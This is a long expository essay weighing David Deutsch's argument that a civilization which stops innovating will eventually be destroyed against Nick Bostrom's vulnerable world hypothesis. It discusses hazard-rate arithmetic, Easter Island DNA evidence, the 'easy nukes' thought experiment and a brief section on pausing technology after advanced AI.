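# Is It More Dangerous to Stop Inventing or to Continue? Natural Threats to a Stagnant Civilization and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

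## Two opposite fears about technology, and the terms needed to compare them

People have always faced natural dangers such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and epidemics. Since 1945 they have also faced dangers of their own making that are large enough to threaten civilization. New knowledge can protect people from natural dangers, but it can also add to the human-made ones. Physicists, philosophers and economists therefore disagree about whether it is riskier for a civilization to keep inventing or to stop.

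The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known proponent of the fear of stopping. He holds that people can solve any problem if they acquire the right knowledge, but that new problems will always arise and nobody can foresee what they will be. A civilization that stops creating knowledge will sooner or later face a pandemic, an asteroid or a climate shift that it doesn't know how to deal with. In a review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, Howard Barnum (2012) summarized Deutsch's view that "sustainability" is an attempt at stasis, and that stasis leads to death. Deutsch does not promise that continued invention will work. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a conversation with the writer Sam Harris (2016), he said that the survival of civilization and of the species is possible but not guaranteed.

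The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposite fear its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, preventive policing and global governance are limited, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

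Research on influenza shows why the two fears seem to conflict. In a 2014 lecture published in the *New Statesman*, the astrophysicist Martin Rees described how researchers in Wisconsin and at Erasmus University in the Netherlands had shown in 2012 that it was surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible. In 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. Officials feared that the work would help terrorists and that a laboratory might have an accident. Yet Rees also looked to advances in microbiology for better ways to contain a pandemic. Stopping enough research to prevent an engineered pandemic may also stop the work needed to develop a vaccine against a natural one.

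Still, Deutsch and Bostrom could both be right. Bostrom's hypothesis is about what happens if development continues under present institutions, and Deutsch's claim is about what happens if it stops. If both are right, neither course is safe by default, and which is more dangerous depends on how fast each danger builds up and whether people can develop protective technologies without also developing dangerous ones. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. He does not recommend a general halt to invention, which he considers unrealistic and ruinous.

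### Where the two fears came from

Both fears are older than the books that made them famous. Rees opened his lecture with H. G. Wells, who told an audience at the Royal Institution in London in 1902 that the human story might be ended by things including something from space, pestilence and, last on his list, "some drug or wrecking madness in the mind of man". The last item was then speculation. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that, apart from a very large comet or asteroid impact, there were probably no significant threats to the existence of the species before the middle of the twentieth century, and that the first human-made threat was the first detonation of an atomic bomb.

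According to the EA Forum's entry on the vulnerable world hypothesis, an early version arguably appears in Bertrand Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Near misses followed during the Cold War. Rees recalled that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of catastrophe at one point in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, admitted after he retired that the world had come within a hairbreadth of nuclear war without realizing it.

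Rees extended the worry beyond nuclear arsenals. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he gave present civilization no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. The diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell doubted that figure in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, saying he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognize a problem. In the 2014 lecture, Rees was concerned that biotechnology may one day give millions of people a power to do harm that only states have had. A small biology laboratory is much easier to hide than a hydrogen bomb program.

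Deutsch came to the subject from the theory of knowledge. His 1994 essay *The evolution of culture* discussed how cultures preserve or change their ideas, and he reworked it for *The Beginning of Infinity* in 2011. He and Rees debated in October 2015. According to the summary on organism.earth, Deutsch traced all problems to a lack of knowledge, while Rees shared his optimism about technology but not about politics. Bostrom's 2019 paper precisely defined a danger that earlier writers had mostly only warned about.

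### What counts as natural, and what counts as a catastrophe

Natural risk is the chance of catastrophe from processes that people did not cause, such as impacts, eruptions and naturally arising diseases. Technological risk is the chance of catastrophe from human inventions, through accident, misuse or conflict. The origin of the event determines which kind of risk it is. A virus that passes from poultry to farmers is a natural risk, even if airliners then spread it around the world in days, whereas the same virus escaping from a laboratory is a technological risk.

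How much harm a natural event does depends on the society it strikes. Rees finds it reassuring that the yearly risk from asteroids, earthquakes and volcanoes is the same for us as it was for the Neanderthals, but he is more worried about pandemics. English villages kept functioning in the fourteenth century after the Black Death had halved their populations, whereas he expects a modern society to be at risk of breakdown as soon as its hospitals overflow, with well under one percent of people dead. So the natural risk of human extinction could stay flat for millennia while the natural risk of a collapse rose.

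That is one reason to distinguish two thresholds. The higher one is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a collapse so complete that their descendants remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never loses power.

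Bostrom calls the lower threshold civilizational devastation, meaning an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts more than a decade. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know what would justify drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or world government, and he thought harm well short of extinction would be enough. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) instead draws on forecasts in which a catastrophe is the death of 10 percent of people, and its author suspects that such a loss would not permanently change humanity's course.

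The choice of threshold can reverse which risk is greater. Suppose, with invented figures, that natural events kill a fifth of humanity once every thousand years on average and never come close to killing everyone. Suppose also that technology has a one in ten thousand chance each year of killing everyone and does no lesser damage. Nature is then ten times as likely as technology to cause devastation, but technology accounts for all of the extinction risk.

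People also disagree about how much the higher threshold, extinction, matters. Rees borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's question of how much worse it is to lose 100 percent of humanity than to lose 90 percent. Some answer that it is worse only because another tenth of humanity dies. Others consider it incomparably worse because extinction also rules out everyone who would have lived later. In an interview with *Undark*, Rees called human extinction most unlikely but said we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilization. Readers who share those expectations could still rank the two dangers either way, depending on how they answer Parfit's question.

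### Three things called stagnation

In everyday economics, stagnation means that output per person has stopped growing. This is the mildest sense of the word, and neither Deutsch's argument nor Bostrom's is mainly about it.

A second sense is a freeze on technology. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model it as technology staying at today's level forever. Under such a freeze, hospitals, power stations and missile silos keep running. The civilization also keeps its standing defences, meaning protection it already knows how to provide and need only maintain, such as the vaccines it can make. It lacks any protection it has yet to discover.

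Deutsch's deeper concern is the suppression of criticism. He calls a society static if its customs suppress criticism and new ideas, so that it changes too slowly for its members to notice. Such a society has to work to stay the same. The P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies* quotes him as saying that it involves a "relentless struggle to prevent knowledge from growing". For example, he told *Der Spiegel* that many traditional societies sacrificed their best food to the gods. Anyone who proposed feeding it to hungry children instead would have died for saying so, and the idea would have been lost.

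These conditions can occur separately. Economies can grow for decades without new inventions as poor countries adopt methods that rich ones already use. Knowledge can grow while output stays flat, for instance if the population shrinks. A parliament can ban a line of research after an open debate and leave everyone free to attack the ban, a freedom that a static society would never allow. It is harder to say whether a freeze on technology could last for centuries without suppressing such criticism, and much of the disagreement about halting technology depends on the answer.

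Stagnation, when used without a qualifier, means a lasting halt in the growth of knowledge and technology. People may choose it, a government may impose it, or it may happen without anyone deciding on it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a world in which bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations as life grows more complex, so the rapid progress of recent centuries levels off.

Bostrom counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, so a complete halt in his sense would mean almost no inventive activity anywhere. He classes that outcome, if permanent, as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose most of what it might have become. By this definition, permanent stagnation is catastrophic even if no asteroid ever strikes. To compare the dangers fairly, one has to count the destruction that a halted civilization would suffer separately from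 the discoveries it would forgo.

### How risk adds up over time

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Suppose it stays constant at *r* per year. At every moment the probability of having survived shrinks in proportion to what is left of it, which makes the chance of surviving *T* years equal to e^(−rT). The chance of a catastrophe at some point within *T* years is the remainder:

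P = 1 − e^(−rT)

With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year (*r* = 0.01), the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent over ten years, 63 percent over a century and 99.3 percent over five centuries. Adding the yearly rates would give 100 percent after a century, which is too high because a catastrophe in year 80 can only happen to a civilization that survived the first 79. For short periods and small rates, *r* times *T* is close enough.

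Under this formula, any constant rate above zero, however low, makes catastrophe nearly certain if *T* is large enough. The host of the *Clearer Thinking* podcast raised this with Ord, using the same 1 percent, and Ord agreed that humanity must make the yearly risk extremely low or keep reducing it. When the rate varies, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace *rT* with the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time.

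Rates from independent sources add, so natural and technological risk can be added together. Freezing technology would not reduce the total to natural risk alone, because the weapons and pathogens people already know how to make would still exist. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize earlier models on this ground for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

The formula fits only one of two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom, gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if no one tries to deflect the asteroid. Transition risk comes from the act of developing something new. If an experiment has a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance is the same this year or in fifty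 years, unless people use the time to make the experiment safer.

As a rough guide, state risks come from nature and transition risks come from technology, but people can create state risks too. During the Cold War, for example, the danger of nuclear war persisted year after year while the arsenals remained in place. Halting technology avoids future transition risks but prolongs any state risks present when the halt begins.

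### What a pause after advanced AI would be

A pause after advanced AI is a deliberate halt or slowdown of consequential technology once AI can do most intellectual work. It differs from the better-known proposals to stop AI itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) discusses one of these, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In his own models, the best course under many of the assumptions he tests is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then wait briefly before deploying it fully.

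A pause after advanced AI would start later than the ban and could cover much more than AI. Machines could already do the research, but people would decide to leave some of it undone, perhaps only in fields such as pathogen engineering or perhaps in nearly every field. The pause might last a few years or have no planned end. In any of these forms it would be a full or partial freeze on technology, but not necessarily stagnation in the economist's sense, since output could keep rising for a long time as machines took over work that people already know how to do. Whether it would also require suppressing criticism depends on how governments enforced it and how they treated people who argued for ending it.

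## The argument that a civilization which stops innovating cannot survive

Deutsch (2005) put a short version of his argument to the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, and he developed it six years later in *The Beginning of Infinity*, mainly in the chapters on optimism and sustainability. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. Problems are inevitable. Knowledge is never complete, the universe keeps producing dangers, and solutions bring new problems of their own.
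2. Nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because to predict a discovery in detail is already to have made it. So nobody can list all the problems ahead, or the ideas that will solve them.
3. Precautions work only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.
4. People can therefore meet an unforeseen danger only by creating new knowledge once it appears, and they have to be quick enough.
5. A society that has stopped creating knowledge cannot do this.
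6. Such a society will eventually meet a danger that destroys it.

Deutsch rejects the picture of the Earth as a spaceship that keeps its passengers alive as long as they don't damage it, a picture that would lead many people to resist the argument. He told Harris that if he stood in Oxford in December with no technology, he would die within hours. People can live there because someone invented clothes, fire and houses, so a cautious civilization has no safe natural condition to go back to. Existing technology doesn't protect people from every threat either. Deutsch said in Oxford that a supernova a few light years away would kill everyone, and that most of the species and civilizations that ever existed are already gone.

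Deutsch used uranium as an example of unpredictable knowledge in a 2023 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. If someone had asked in 1900 what people would need to know to have plentiful electricity in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. A machine built in 1900 that was incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that in every line of research, people who confine themselves to a fixed field can make small improvements but eventually reach a dead end.

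Astronomers already know that supernovae are dangerous, though. A civilization that stopped all research would be defenseless against one even if it foresaw the danger, because it would never have worked out what to do. So the case against a total and permanent halt barely depends on the claim about unpredictability. That claim matters more against a selective halt, in which people keep working on the threats they know about and give up all other research.

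### Why Deutsch blames all evils on a lack of knowledge

In the chapter on optimism, Deutsch states what he calls the principle of optimism, that all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge. He means this literally, and he applied it to war in an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. The principle rests on the claim that any change people might want to make to the world, such as curing a disease or deflecting a comet, is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable once they know how. Deutsch argues that there is no third possibility, because a barrier that no amount of knowledge could overcome would itself be a regularity in nature, and so a law. If no law forbids removing some evil and the evil is still there, people lack the knowledge of how to remove it.

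Harris tried to find a gap in this argument. He imagined two expert surgeons with a friend who has appendicitis, on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese. The surgeons know exactly what to do but still can't operate. Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge on the island would be enough to save the friend. He counted this as a limit that physics places on people in a particular place at a particular time.

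That concession is bigger than it may look, because the principle is about what people could do with the right knowledge, not whether they will get it before the patient dies. It also doesn't imply that each new piece of knowledge makes the world safer, since a person can know how to make a poison without knowing the antidote. Deutsch himself told Harris that, in some ways, misusing knowledge just once could be enough to end the whole human project.

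### Static and dynamic societies

If survival depends on creating knowledge in time, the kind of society people live in matters a great deal. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes static from dynamic societies by how ideas pass from one generation to the next. In a static society, the ideas that last are those that disable people's ability to criticize them, for instance by making doubt shameful or frightening. In a dynamic society, ideas last by surviving criticism, which true or useful ideas tend to do. People in static societies are just as creative, but they use their creativity to conform more exactly.

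Deutsch regards nearly all of human history as static. He told Harris that our species has existed for between 50,000 and 200,000 years, and that for most of that time tools changed so little that researchers can't distinguish artifacts made 10,000 years apart. There were exceptions. Dargo (2021), in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, summarizes the contrast Deutsch's book draws between static Sparta and dynamic Athens, whose golden age ended when Sparta defeated it. Deutsch's book also describes Renaissance Florence, where the friar Savonarola turned the city against the new art and learning. Deutsch thinks the European Enlightenment is the only such exception that has lasted, and that the West is still partway through the change from a static society to a dynamic one.

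Deutsch says the Enlightenment discovered how to have a tradition of criticism, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. This sounds contradictory because traditions keep things the same and criticism tries to change them. Deutsch told Walker that people once had apparently unanswerable arguments that it couldn't work. They argued, for example, that if everyone could vote, 51 percent of the people would tax the other 49 percent into starvation, but nothing like that happened. A society with such a tradition can change quickly without collapsing, and Deutsch thinks people need this ability when an unfamiliar danger appears.

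### Problem-solving and precaution

Deutsch concludes that people should care more about their general ability to solve problems than about avoiding particular harms. He compares this to medicine, where someone who has just been punched on the nose needs treatment, not lessons in avoiding punches. He argues that if medical researchers gave up on cures and studied only prevention, they would achieve little of either. He doesn't object to prevention as such, and he sees little to argue about when people know that a disaster is coming and can avoid it for less than the disaster would cost.

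Wealth matters here because an idea is of little use to people who can't carry it out. In the book, Deutsch defines wealth as the range of physical changes that people can bring about. Knowing how to make a vaccine will save few lives without factories, refrigerators and nurses. A precaution that makes a society poorer therefore also makes it less able to deal with the next problem, whatever that is.

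This puts him at odds with the precautionary principle. In the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, the philosopher Rupert Read defines it as the rule that if an action could cause widespread harm, its advocates have to show that it won't. Deutsch argues that the civilizations that failed in the past were so poor and ignorant that their caution about innovation only made things worse, and that nobody can be sure our own knowledge doesn't have equally dangerous gaps. He concludes that a truly cautious civilization would innovate, because that policy would always have helped in the past.

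The argument is clever, but it assumes that future inventions, like those of ancient civilizations, can't kill everyone on Earth. If one can, we can learn little from earlier societies about whether it is safe to go ahead, and nobody would be left to fix the mistake.

His example in 2005 was climate change. Speaking as a layman who accepted the prevailing theory, he said it was already too late to avoid a disaster, and that the Kyoto Protocol's limits on emissions would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and only postpone the problem a little. He wanted far more work on lowering the temperature, perhaps with swarms of mirrors in space, and on adapting to a warmer climate. He later told Horgan that cutting emissions should come third, after geoengineering and protecting people from the climate.

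The example also shows a risk of Deutsch's preference. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so if the mirrors prove harder to build than he hoped, a civilization that was counting on them will have a larger problem than the one it started with. Prevention gives people more time to invent, which is valuable by Deutsch's own argument.

### What happened on Easter Island

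Deutsch's example of a static society that failed is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, whose people carved the giant stone statues called moai. In Dargo's summary, the islanders cut down their forests to move the statues and to get wood for canoes, houses and fires, and their troubles grew as the trees ran out. Deutsch argues that every society runs into trouble, and that the islanders failed because their static society couldn't think of anything new to do about it. Other writers had told the story as a warning against using up resources. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026) also classes Easter Island as a static society, alongside feudal Europe.

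In the usual version, the island once had about 15,000 people. After they destroyed the forest, famine and war supposedly killed most of them in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at only 1,500 to 3,000, so the collapse would have killed 80 to 90 percent.

A loss on that scale should be detectable in the DNA of the survivors' descendants, who would all have inherited it from a small number of people. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for this signature by sequencing the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These people probably lived after the supposed collapse but were born before the 1860s, when slave raids and disease nearly wiped out the population. The researchers used their DNA to reconstruct the size of the breeding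 population over the previous 100 generations. It was smallest about 800 years before these people were born, around the time Polynesians settled the island, and then grew steadily.

The same DNA pattern can fit more than one history, so the team also simulated many possible histories, some with a second crash in the 1600s and some without, and compared the results with the real genomes. The best match had no second crash. The researchers rejected histories in which only 10 to 50 percent of the islanders survived, because these fitted badly. The result is less informative about smaller losses, so a modest decline could still have happened.

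So Easter Island did not destroy itself in the way the story requires. Moreno-Mayar said in a University of Copenhagen press release (2024) that he considers the idea of ecological suicide part of a colonial narrative about supposedly primitive people who couldn't manage their own resources. But Moreno-Mayar and colleagues note that their data concern population and can't measure ecological damage. The island did lose its trees, probably through both felling and the rats the settlers brought, and without wood for canoes the islanders eventually gave up long voyages. The DNA also can't show whether the islanders suppressed criticism, which would make their society static in Deutsch's sense.

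The real catastrophe came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population. After a smallpox outbreak, only about 110 people remained. This fits Deutsch's general argument better than the legend does, since a danger the islanders could not have foreseen struck a society that didn't know how to resist it. But the danger came from other people with better ships and weapons, and a halted civilization that covered the whole Earth would have no such neighbors. And even if the islanders' society was static, it had coped for about six centuries on a small and increasingly treeless island before the raiders came.

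### From "eventually" to "soon"

Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on Easter Island, and its conclusion could be true even if every historical example were wrong. But the conclusion doesn't specify when a civilization that stops innovating forever will be destroyed. The six steps are equally compatible with the civilization lasting another century or another hundred million years.

Deutsch did suggest a timescale when he and Harris were discussing why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. He speculated that most of them may settle into a comfortable stasis, and imagined a society a million times richer than ours in which everybody does the same thing all the time and nobody really suffers. He said something like a nearby supernova would eventually destroy it, on a scale of tens or hundreds of millions of years. If such a disaster comes once every 10 million years on average, the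 chance of one during a thousand-year halt is about 0.01 percent. Our own civilization is much poorer and more fragile than the one he imagined, so its risk would be higher, but it would have to be vastly higher for disaster to be likely soon.

Deutsch also said that even a static society could survive a supernova if it had already built automatic machines to suppress supernovas. He had told Harris earlier that creating knowledge takes effort but that applying it can be automatic, as when water reaches a house without anyone carrying it. So a civilization's chances depend partly on how much it knows when it stops innovating. Its existing defences might even protect it from some dangers that nobody has foreseen, which makes the third premise too strong. A store of grain helps after a failed harvest whether the cause is a volcano or an unknown fungus, and people slowed epidemics by isolating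 the sick long before they knew about microbes.

Another difficulty is that, in Deutsch's account of history, humans survived 50,000 years or more of almost complete stasis. He answers that they came close to extinction. He told the podcaster Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that genetic evidence points to a bottleneck in the human population about 70,000 years ago, and that all our cousin species have died out. These are good reasons to think that early humans lived dangerously, but the dangers were spread over tens of thousands of years, and people then had no granaries, hospitals or telescopes.

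Deutsch would probably object to putting a rate on any of this. He said in 2005 that probability was the wrong way to discuss survival, which depends on whether people create the relevant knowledge in time. In a 2011 talk, he argued that science can't predict anything whose course the growth of knowledge will affect, and that attempts to do so are biased toward bad outcomes. When readers of the forum LessWrong debated the talk under the title *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, one commenter replied that a forecaster who knows about such a bias can correct for it by allowing some probability for solutions that nobody has thought of yet. Whoever is right, the objection is weakest for a halted civilization, because there would be no growth of knowledge to upset the forecast and supernovas would go on exploding at the same rate as before.

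### Temporary and partial halts

A 50-year halt would leave people without new defenses against anything that struck during it. It would also delay later discoveries, perhaps by the full 50 years, so people might still be unprepared for a danger that arrived long after the halt ended. Both effects would make people less safe, but they wouldn't make destruction nearly certain, as the argument shows a permanent halt would.

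Deutsch can use the uranium example to argue against a partial halt. If nobody can tell which field will produce the idea that one day saves everyone, closing any field might be a fatal mistake. But there is usually more than one way to solve a problem. Deutsch told Walker that an inventor in 1900 who wanted more electricity would have had to choose among steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy. A world without nuclear physics would have had fewer options, and perhaps dirtier air, but it would still have had electric light. Banning one field makes some future problems harder to solve, but it is fatal only if one of those problems is deadly and cannot be solved any other way.

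Deutsch doesn't claim that every halt is fatal. When Walker asked him for a case in which stopping a technology would be right, he said there might be an argument for a moratorium on gain-of-function research under some circumstances. His main worry was that bad actors wouldn't obey it. In his interview with Patel, he also accepted that it could be reasonable to make laboratories safer before resuming such work.

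### Whether a static society could start again

Deutsch's side has a stronger reply: a temporary halt may become permanent. To stop people from inventing, a government has to stop them from trying out ideas, and it may end up punishing anyone who says the ban is a mistake. After a few generations, hardly anyone might remember how to run an experiment or why it was useful to contradict one's elders. The civilization would then lack the abilities it needed to end the halt.

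Some historical evidence supports his view. He told Harris that people tried several times to establish a tradition of criticism and failed every time but once. He said stasis could happen again, and that it can be prevented only if people want to prevent it and work at it. He compared the West to the passengers of a well-designed submarine who think they are in a motorboat and are about to open the hatches for a better view.

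A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of restarting. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys a static civilization, and *s* the yearly chance that it starts making progress again. If both stay constant, the chance that the disaster comes first is

h / (h + s)

On Deutsch's account, people took up to 200,000 years to escape from stasis the first time, which suggests a value for *s* of about 1 in 200,000. If a fatal disaster comes once every 10 million years on average, the chance that one comes before the society escapes is about 2 percent. If one comes every 200,000 years, the chance is 50 percent. A single escape is weak evidence for a rate, and a future static society might be harder to escape from because its rulers would have better surveillance. It might also be easier, because the first people to escape had to invent the tradition of criticism, while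 their successors could read about it.

Deutsch calls the static societies of the past unimaginably horrible by present standards. By his account, even if a static society eventually began innovating again, its people would have suffered terribly in the meantime.

It is much less clear that a deliberate halt would produce such a society. Athens lost a war, and Florence fell under the influence of a preacher who wanted its new culture destroyed. Neither case is much like a country that bans one kind of research and lets people keep arguing about the ban. Deutsch is confident that societies can recover where criticism survives. He blames the slower progress of the past 50 years on specific mistakes in academic life, and he told Patel that people can undo them.

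## The argument that some discoveries destroy any civilization that cannot govern them

Deutsch expects societies to recover from their mistakes, but they can do so only if they survive them. Bostrom's 2019 paper is about inventions that could do too much damage for a society to recover the first time somebody misuses them. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the others are gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. He considers the overall effect overwhelmingly positive. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and in the last two centuries people have become much richer and longer-lived.

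Nobody has yet drawn a black ball from the urn. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people have never been especially careful about what they invent and cannot un-invent it. Some civilizations have been destroyed by the inventions of others. European ships and weapons were in effect a black ball for many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. But Bostrom knows of no whole civilization destroyed by its own inventions. The nearest case he gives, in a note, is Easter Island, but he relies on an account of its collapse that DNA evidence has since undermined.

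### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to make. On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, would have been enough.

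Szilard sees at once that he must keep this secret. But few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. He persuades Albert Einstein to help him warn President Roosevelt, as he did in reality. The government then bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories but can't explain the reason. Thousands of dismissed physicists and students wonder what it is. Some work it out and tell their friends, and scientists in other countries discover it independently.

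Once the method is known, governments can only try to control the materials. They can't get rid of all metal, and even if they confiscate window panes, broken glass will lie around for years and people will hide batteries. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just want to see what happens begin to destroy cities. The authorities respond with informers, house raids and execution on the spot for anyone who has the forbidden materials. People abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity.

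In the more pessimistic version, order breaks down and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody left can build a bomb. The survivors still remember how the bomb works, so the danger returns as soon as their descendants relearn how to make glass and batteries.

People were lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion costs only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. The obstacle is the material, and nobody could have known in 1933 how large an obstacle it would be. Even in 1945, when the bomb was nearly finished, Admiral William Leahy, the top American military officer, predicted that it would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry and said he spoke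 as an expert in explosives.

Nielsen also imagined a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers flames. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a spark. Burning magnesium is hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the deserts and consumes everything. Nielsen did only rough checks on the chemistry, but the example shows why a long safe history is weak reassurance. The inhabitants were safe only because they didn't understand magnesium. None of this is evidence that our urn contains a black ball, but it does make it hard to be confident that there isn't one.

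### The exact hypothesis

In full, Bostrom's hypothesis is that if people go on developing technology, they will at some point gain abilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless they have left the semi-anarchic default condition far enough behind. He defines that condition by three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Every state forbids murder, for example, and murders still happen.
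2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when the stakes are high and their vital security interests are involved.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation, as he defines it, would be far worse than anything in the past century. A death toll of 15 percent of humanity is more than twice the combined share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression reduced world output by about 15 percent at most, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

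The hypothesis can be true even if civilization survives forever, because people might leave the default condition in time. A vulnerability can also end. The danger in the "easy nukes" story would end if someone invented an affordable defense, or if people lost the ability to make the bombs. If no defense is possible and people never forget how to make the bombs, the world remains vulnerable permanently.

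Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question. He claims only that the strength of the case for drastic controls is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, though critics often read his paper as a prediction of doom or a plan for a police state. Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under today's institutions. He assumed this for most of his life and now doubts it. He thinks that many technology enthusiasts assume it without arguing for it.

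### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the standard example of what Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization with it. Ease and destructiveness can make up for each other. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a type-1 vulnerability. But if the same team could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have each tried to obtain both nuclear and biological weapons.

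The argument depends on the size of the world's population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people today. If each of them destroyed one city, even without coordinating, few cities would remain.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, even if none of them are fanatics. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side fires first annihilates the other and survives almost unharmed. Even a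 government that wants only to be left alone then has a reason to attack, because it knows that its rival is making the same calculation. The real world may have been closer to this scenario than most people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States knew where all the Soviet submarines were.

In type 2b, the damage comes from a huge number of people who each do a little harm. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating would have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3. Bostrom concedes that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet, since carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the distant past. A synthetic chemical with delayed effects would be a more realistic example. More generally, he supposes that some action saves each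 person a fraction *X* of yearly income, and that civilization falls if half of humanity takes it. Judging by how little most people give to charity abroad, he guesses that an *X* of less than 1 percent would tempt enough people to take it.

A type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that strikes even though everyone involved is responsible and well coordinated. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would take part in the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned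 islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom observes that if the physicists had made a similar mistake about the atmosphere, all life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

He admits that the atomic bomb isn't a pure example. If the calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, the Americans might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, which would have made it a type 2a case. A purer example would be a particle accelerator that turned the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but the calculation could be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that they put the risk at one in a billion, that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error, and that the true risk in those cases is 1 percent. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times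 their estimate.

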